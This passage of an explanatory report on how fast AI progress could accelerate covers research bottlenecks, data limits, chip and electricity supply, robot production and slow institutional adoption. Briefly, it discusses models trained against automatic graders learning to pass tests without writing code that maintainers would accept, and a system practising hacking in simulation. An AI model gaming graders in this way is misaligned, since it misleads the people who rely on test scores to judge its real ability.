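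The limit that Amdahl's law puts on the speedup rises as automation spreads, from 10 times when AI does 90% of the work to 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their economic model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. If it doesn't, the tasks that lag behind eventually limit the overall speed, as in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

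A similar limit applies to the software that AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, even perfecting that one would only double the system's efficiency. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It might help less with new model designs, which researchers can check only by training a model.

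### Waiting for results and working in parallel

Some research takes time no matter how much labour and compute a company has. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a run that long, there could be at most four generations a year. More chips shorten a run only up to a point, because each step of training starts from the result of the step before.

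Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual formulas leave out such limits. In those formulas, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in an afternoon. For example, he says that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

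In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers and equipment or the ability to divide up their work and combine the results. He calls this ability parallelization technology, and Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of research effort grows, r determines whether progress accelerates, as in the simpler models. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

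AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experiment records instantly. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of a model share its biases, which makes them more likely to pursue the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

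Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to using past growth rates to predict one, and especially to predict its timing. In the past, research usually had too few researchers, so the historical record contains little evidence about what happens when there are more than it can coordinate.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

If full-sized experiments take too much compute, researchers could get better at extrapolating from small ones. Suppose a company has enough research compute for one frontier-sized experiment. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the company can do 1,000 experiments instead. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, so such extrapolation can work for a method researchers already understand. Predicting which of two untried methods will be better at large scale is harder.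 A single improvement in extrapolation would also only raise the limit on progress. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as it advanced.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought suggests that they could progressively shorten experiments and training runs, so that progress keeps accelerating. Ten doublings of training efficiency would cut a three-month run to about two hours if a company only wanted to reproduce the same model. But it would probably use much of the gain to train a better one. If experiments have to match the largest model in effective size, greater efficiency doesn't allow more of them, because the experiments grow with the model.

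Choosing experiments well may be the most promising way round these limits, because it relies on thinking, which an automated workforce has in abundance. An AI that needs a tenth as many experiments per discovery can make as many discoveries as a rival with ten times the chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI is already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed. One defence of *AI 2027* estimates that the best researchers at AI companies use compute about 10 times as well as the median employee, and that superhuman AI might use it 100 times as well as the best. The second estimate extrapolates far beyond any human researcher. It also assumes that AI will be good at judging ideas, but two participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought AI would find judging ideas much harder than generating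 them.

A company can also avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Chan and colleagues think this could plausibly keep progress going between full runs, but say it is unclear how far it could go.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each achieves. If those with small budgets found nearly as many useful improvements as those with large ones, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also propose checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better training data. If most of that progress came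 from data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

Giving whole teams of people different budgets would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. Companies could also ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

Managers' answers about doubling their research staff would show whether σ is close to zero, because the extra researchers would then add almost nothing. But the answers would hardly help distinguish between higher values of σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 if σ is 0.5 and 1.5 if σ is 2, and no manager can judge so finely. With a 1,000-fold increase in labour, the results in these two cases differ by a factor of more than 100. Companies can't test this by hiring people, but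 they can run a thousand times as many AI agents, at least on a small problem.

Trammell proposes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much they can raise that size. However, a test on a small model can't detect improvements that appear only at large scale. As Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, testing those takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

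## Would better AI research bring better AI at everything else?

An AI could become superb at AI research while staying mediocre at law, sales or surgery. Progress could still accelerate, because the feedback loop depends only on research skill. But an AI would need much broader abilities to dominate the world. Forecasters often assume that research skill would soon lead to those abilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the *AI 2027* team has separate milestones for AI that can take over AI research and AI that could automate all white-collar work. He expects the first kind to build the second quickly.

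Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that they won't. Their model separates narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research. What happens to broad capability depends on what might be called the pass-through, the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability accelerates if

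(strength of the research loop) + (change in the pass-through) > 1

The strength of the loop is how much faster, in percent, algorithms improve when efficiency is 1% higher. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "superelasticity" for the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. It is negative if the pass-through falls as efficiency rises.

In the example from Chan and colleagues, the loop has a strength of 1.39, and each doubling of software quality makes its growth rate 1.31 times as high. If each doubling also cut the pass-through by 10%, the growth rate of broad capability would still rise, to 1.18 times its previous value (1.31 × 0.9). With a 30% cut, it would fall to 0.92 times its previous value (1.31 × 0.7), even as AI research kept speeding up.

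Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall if developers lack data on practical work. They also call their division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration might well include mathematics and much of programming, and the gains could later spread.

### Why tasks with quick checks improve fastest

Developers teach models many skills through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess in four hours of training.

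Suppose a skill takes 10,000 attempts to learn. If each attempt takes a minute and 1,000 copies of the model practise at once, learning takes ten minutes. If the skill is negotiating contracts that take three months each, and the developer can arrange 100 negotiations at a time, learning takes 25 years.

Many kinds of work are more like the negotiations. A manager's decision can take years to pay off, and nobody can rerun those years with a different decision. A simulated voter can respond to a speech instantly, but a model that practises on simulated voters may learn to persuade only them. In biology, researchers have to wait for cells and patients to respond, and the experiments are expensive.

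Robots can learn some physical skills in simulation. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure gave a virtual robot years of walking practice in a few hours. The trained model then worked on a real robot without any changes. But simulation works less well for many other tasks, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Lee thinks similar gaps explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales, and he doubts that it will severely disrupt other professions by 2028. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is more optimistic about robots and expects them to follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge numbers of examples and then improved through practice.

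Automatic graders can also overstate how useful a model's code is. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding test. A model trained against such a grader could get better at passing the test without writing more code that maintainers would accept.

### What happened in mathematics

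Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check a numerical answer or a formal proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

In early 2026, AI began to prove minor conjectures that mathematicians had left open. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* describes Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that n points on a plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. The model found that far more are possible. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper on the disproof to one of the field's top journals without hesitation.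 OpenAI published ten more proofs in August. In the autumn, its AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

These results are strong evidence that AI can go from school level to the research frontier within about two years where answers are easy to check. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of thinking, even within mathematics. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that choosing what to prove can be at least half the work. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would still never find the Erdős problem by trying them all. Ord found very little evidence on whether AI can ask good questions or open up new fields. No automatic test exists for these skills, so developers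 can't easily train them, although a model might acquire them from other training.

### Patel's argument and the objections to it

Patel replied that AI had now solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. He also thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can matter more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can measure that. Many advances also come from persistence and combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

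Patel therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is a large change from *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he argued that training on checkable outcomes was "doomed" if human-like learners really were close.

Testing a new model design takes far more computing power than checking a proof, which weakens the comparison with mathematics. Patel's argument is more convincing for the many improvements that small experiments can confirm.

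*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers several critics, including a reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day and wrote that he was seeing nothing like this. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't do the job of his video editor. Yet it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to fit that much progress into a single year. But GPT-6 was also developed with far more computing power than GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show how much research alone would achieve.

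Cindy Wu raised a harder objection, that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without cheating, and in finding the data to do so. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures of general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that better ways of learning tend to spread. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programming.

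On data, Patel cited a study he had paid for, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. That answers Wu for initial training, but later training often depends on more specialised work. Reed reports that at Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure.

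In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a position between Patel and his critics. He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it would dramatically change the models themselves.

### Could AI learn jobs for which it has no data?

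Davidson accepts that today's methods would need an enormous amount of data to automate the whole economy. But in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that automated researchers would invent methods that learn from as few examples as people do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to do string theory.

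With such an algorithm, AI companies could collect the remaining data quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that job. But firms might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson suggests that an AI company could offer a firm exclusive use of the AI trained on its data, though AI would then learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

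Davidson expects data to slow the explosion itself in two ways. Companies now improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples from scratch. New techniques will also lack the millions of tutorials and programs that models learned the current ones from. He would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

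Davidson also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they would delay every step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, adding 50% to each gives 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the delay grew from 50% to 100% and then to 167%, every step would take 12 months, so his conclusion depends on the delay staying roughly proportional. He concedes that data shortages could significantly postpone the automation of AI research, since companies have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement.

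Reed thinks that learning from data more efficiently wouldn't help with most tasks, because the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet is full of descriptions and advice, but it rarely records the steps people took to do the work. Claude, for instance, can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either, because whether a product or a political campaign is any good depends on preferences that people reveal only when they buy or vote. AIs doing research inside a data centre might therefore keep raising their test scores without getting better at anything outside it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes a related idea from Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an AI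 has to keep learning from experience.

Davidson's answer is to test new learning methods on work very unlike the work used to develop them. A company could develop a method on mathematics and programming, then try it on an online game, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. If it worked on all of them, it would probably work on other jobs too. This is a good answer for jobs that new employees learn largely by watching, such as bookkeeping, but it is less convincing for winning elections or running large companies, where examples are few and luck plays a large part.

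Both men expect AI to need some contact with the world, but they disagree about whether a few months of recordings would be enough or companies would first have to put AI to work throughout the economy, at great expense. An AI might also become dangerous without learning every job. Christiano argues in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that people would have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Such a system could, for example, practise hacking on simulated networks.

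### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

AI is uneven even at very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar ones. Each question had made at least one earlier model fail, and at least three out of four people had answered each group's original question correctly.

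The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%, while Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93% on a single try to 74%.

A model with an independent 2% chance of a mistake on each attempt would get all 16 attempts right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than that because it nearly always failed the same few questions and was consistent on the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they sometimes got right.

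The result doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, and nobody asked them to repeat the test. The questions also exaggerate how often AI fails at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose ones that earlier models got wrong.

Errors in interpreting images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models did best on mathematical questions and worst on visual ones, while people showed the opposite pattern. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones. So skill at reasoning has not brought equal skill at interpreting images. A shortage of checkable answers can't fully explain this, because a computer can easily mark a question about counting mugs. Developers may have worked less on visual tasks, and they are catching up fast.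 Claude Fable's consistency score rose from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

### How would anyone recognise transfer?

The clearest evidence would be a model that got much better at work its developers had not trained it to do. A company could train one model further on only mathematics and programming, then compare it with the original at negotiating, selling or using unfamiliar software, judging both by real results. Higher scores on legal tests mean little if the company has bought a lot of legal training data. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model improved at a task because it was trained on it.

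Researchers could also measure how much experience each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. A steep drop from one generation to the next would make Davidson's case much stronger. He says it is unclear how much language models have improved in this respect. If every new skill kept requiring its own practice environment, Reed would look right.

Some forecasts could serve as tests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Even so, Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. How AI learned these skills would matter as much as whether it had them. Beating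 a new game after a few hours of play would be good evidence of transfer, but beating it after a million simulated rounds would only repeat what AlphaZero did with chess.

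## Could chips, electricity and factories hold AI back?

Shortages of chips or electricity could delay a takeoff, and a shortage of robots and factories could limit its effects. A software intelligence explosion would make AI more capable without new chips, but until one begins, progress depends heavily on growing computing power, which takes chip factories, power stations and money. However capable an AI became, it would still need machines, materials and laboratories to change much in the physical world.

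### The supply of chips

The combined computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. By January 2026 it had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the boom of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total computing power of all chips sold will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, because recent sales make up most of it. That growth would turn 15 million H100-equivalents into about 94 million in two years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted 100 million by the end of 2027.

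Chip manufacturers can't speed up production much at short notice. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production there in late 2024. Processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This memory is scarce, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists memory and packaging among the bottlenecks that delay data centres, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines.

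Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. All three companies rely on TSMC, which does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, so a war, blockade or severe earthquake there could stop most new supply at once. Existing chips would keep working, but if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, three fifths of the computing power the world will have in a year hasn't been made yet. A halt would badly hurt any plan that relied on larger training runs, but would matter much less to a software explosion that had already begun.

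### Why computing power can outgrow electricity

*The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, November 2026) projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. Their electricity use would grow by about 16% a year, while AI computing power is growing by 150%.

The difference arises partly because most data centres do other work, such as storing files and running websites. Earlier in 2026 the IEA expected electricity use to triple in AI-focused data centres and rise by 40% in conventional ones, bringing the total to 950 terawatt-hours. Those figures imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, about a third of all data-centre electricity use that year.

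Chips are also doing more computing per unit of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen by about 40% a year.

If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will multiply nearly 100-fold by 2030. But if AI-focused centres use three times as much electricity by then, as the IEA projects, and efficiency rises 1.4-fold a year, they can run only about 16 times as much computing. To reach 100 times, efficiency would have to double every year. It may have doubled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, while AI-focused centres used 50% more electricity. However, that comparison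 exaggerates the improvement, because chips sold late in the year used little electricity before it ended. If the IEA's projection is right, the growth of computing power will probably slow.

The world has enough electricity, since data centres would use only about 3% of it in 2030. The difficulty is getting enough to a particular site in time. Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, whereas the most recent American power stations above three gigawatts took around five years. Some companies are building gas power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas power to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, but gas turbines are scarce. Orders for them rose 70% in 2025, and a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings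 in demand.

### How large could a training run be by 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. The table gives the results as multiples of GPT-4's training compute, which was roughly 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
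| --- | --- |
| Electricity, at one campus | 500–15,000 times |
| Electricity, across several sites | 1,000–100,000 times |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000–300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000–10 million times |
| Delays in passing data through the model and between chips | 150,000–5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit. Such a run would be 5,000 times the size of the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. At the same efficiency and duration, it would need 135 gigawatts. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about six gigawatts.

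The assumption about longer training runs now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because developers want to start again with better methods. If AI made algorithms improve faster, a long run would go out of date even sooner.

Data centres are still growing quickly enough for the forecast to come true. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, they could complete a training run about 500 times the size of GPT-4's. A run 10,000 times the size would need a site 20 times as large. If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, such a site could exist in about two and a half years. However, Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach only 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January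 2028. If that is the next record, the doubling time will be nearer eleven months, and a large enough site will take almost four years. Training for longer or across several sites would make the run possible sooner.

### Could the money run out first?

The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and expected to spend 75% more in 2026. That is too much to pay out of profits, so they increasingly depend on lenders.

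Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and investors then lent nearly all of the $50 billion. A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the riskiest $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

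The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and McKinsey projects demand for 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion. Both views could be right about different years. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows about 1.5-fold a year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing power requires spending to rise about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending would grow from $700 billion in 2026 to $5.6 trillion in 2030, or roughly 5% of the world's current annual output. Investors would provide that much only if AI were already earning trillions.

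A company can also get more computing power by outbidding other users for existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so in principle they could have used three to five times as much without any new chips.

### What better software can't replace

Self-improving software could make up for chip shortages for a time. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software becomes about 500 times as good in 17 months, while chip growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply computing power less than fourfold. Delays at a chip factory would hardly matter over that period, as long as the company had enough computing power for its experiments. Once software neared its limit, further progress would again depend on chips.

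However, algorithms alone cannot add power stations or robot arms. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raised output only about fourfold, so AI would have to expand the physical economy to raise output much further.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might increase physical output, at first by directing human workers. AI could watch each worker through a phone camera, give advice in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that average workers would become about twice as productive and average organisations about three times as productive, mostly by catching up with the best. People who had lost office jobs would take manual ones, doubling the number of manual workers. Combined, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

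That estimate is probably too high for the first few years. The best firms often have better equipment as well as better management, and doubling the number of workers on the same machines wouldn't double output. Still, this stage could start without any advance in robotics, and even a threefold gain would be very large.

### Robots that build robots

The next stage begins when robots can do all the work of making more robots, including mining the materials and building the factories. Growth then no longer depends on the number of human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

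One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could replace all its equipment and buildings in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a $100,000 humanoid robot working day and night at twice the usual pace could do $240,000 of work a year and so pay for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population that fast would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, though cheap AI labour in place of human engineers and managers might bring it back down to about one year. After adjusting for real conditions, they settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's robot population most recently took six years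 to double.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from much more detailed data. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers and reinvested everything it produced. Output would double in about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months. Without fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years.

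These growth rates apply to an economy that is already automated, and growth would be slower before then. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

Growth could speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. If the same held for robots and the doubling time started at a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. After five and a quarter years, there would be over 500 times as many robots. This assumes that the factories, mines and power stations robots depend on become cheaper at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar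 acknowledge that one type of equipment that stayed expensive could slow everything else.

In their last stage, very small machines take over because small things can copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce that quickly, but they can't build power stations. Nobody knows how to make a tiny machine that could, so this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

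### What robots can do now

Today's robots are a long way from running a factory. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots were reliably delivering food, inspecting remote sites and picking items in warehouses, but that robotic assembly was mostly still in the laboratory. The most advanced robot they found for assembling flat-pack furniture could position one type of plank, while a person put in all the screws. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, though they can work longer hours. The main obstacle was that a robot trained on one task rarely coped with new objects or places.

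Binder argues that control, not hardware, limits what robots can do. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent directs them. He expects that an AI that could do every remote job could direct them too. This persuasively answers doubts about current robots' skills, but someone would still have to build enough robots.

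Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output has been doubling every six months, but it started very small, and most of the robots have been for research and publicity. Denain and Rivière found that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current reducer production would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

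Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each did the work of three people by running day and night, 10 million would replace 30 million workers, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. Their estimate leaves out robots that help build robots and assumes human managers run the expansion.

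Raw materials seem less likely to stop growth. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow the economy. He expects only cheap oil to run out, and only after the economy has grown severalfold. But supplies of some materials may still grow slowly, and a missing material can hold up a factory even if it normally costs little. The IEA warns that some data-centre equipment depends on minerals from a few producers, notably China, and that trade restrictions have already affected these minerals.

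### Experiments that can't be hurried

Amdahl's law also applies to testing new technology. If AI produces ideas much faster than laboratories can test them, the speed of testing will limit progress.

Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with a week of thinking and four weeks of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking instant, the total falls from 50 weeks to 40. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only three rounds, the total falls to 12. Extra laboratories let researchers test more ideas at once, and simulations can replace some tests, but neither can shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

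In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This is most plausible in fields with quick experiments or good simulations. In fields that need large new facilities, progress might not accelerate until an industrial explosion is already under way.

### Would better planning remove the delays?

Estimates based on past factories may underrate what a superintelligent planner could do. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* points out that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, a rival rocket company that faces the same physics. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Much of the usual delay must therefore come from permits or from how people organise the work, which AI could improve.

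The commenter guesses that factories would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Denain and Rivière expect production of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Going from there to a billion in a year would take about 12 doublings, or one a month, but even the Shanghai factory took eight months to build. Converting car factories would help with the early doublings, but later ones would need new factories, suppliers and far more electricity, all within weeks. Planning five times better could plausibly turn a decade of industrial growth into two years. Doing it in one year would probably take new ways of making things as well as better planning.

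## Could firms, laws and governments hold AI back?

Institutions could slow a takeoff in two ways. Firms and public bodies could be slow to adopt AI, which would delay its effects on the economy. Or companies and governments could restrict AI research, which would slow the growth of capability. Most of the evidence is about how people use AI, but a fast takeoff depends more on AI research.

### Why new technologies spread slowly

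*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, such as language models; developing products; deciding to use those products; and changing organisations, skills and laws to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the last to be the slowest.

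Narayanan's main example, from his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, is the electrification of factories. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric ones but kept the old system of belts and gears, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could power machines anywhere in the building, letting owners arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan thinks this stage will take decades for AI and has not really started, even in software.

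Caution adds to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating whether an offender will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old techniques. One newer tool, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

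Those figures show that people can start using AI very quickly, but not that their work changes much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes without seeing any more patients.

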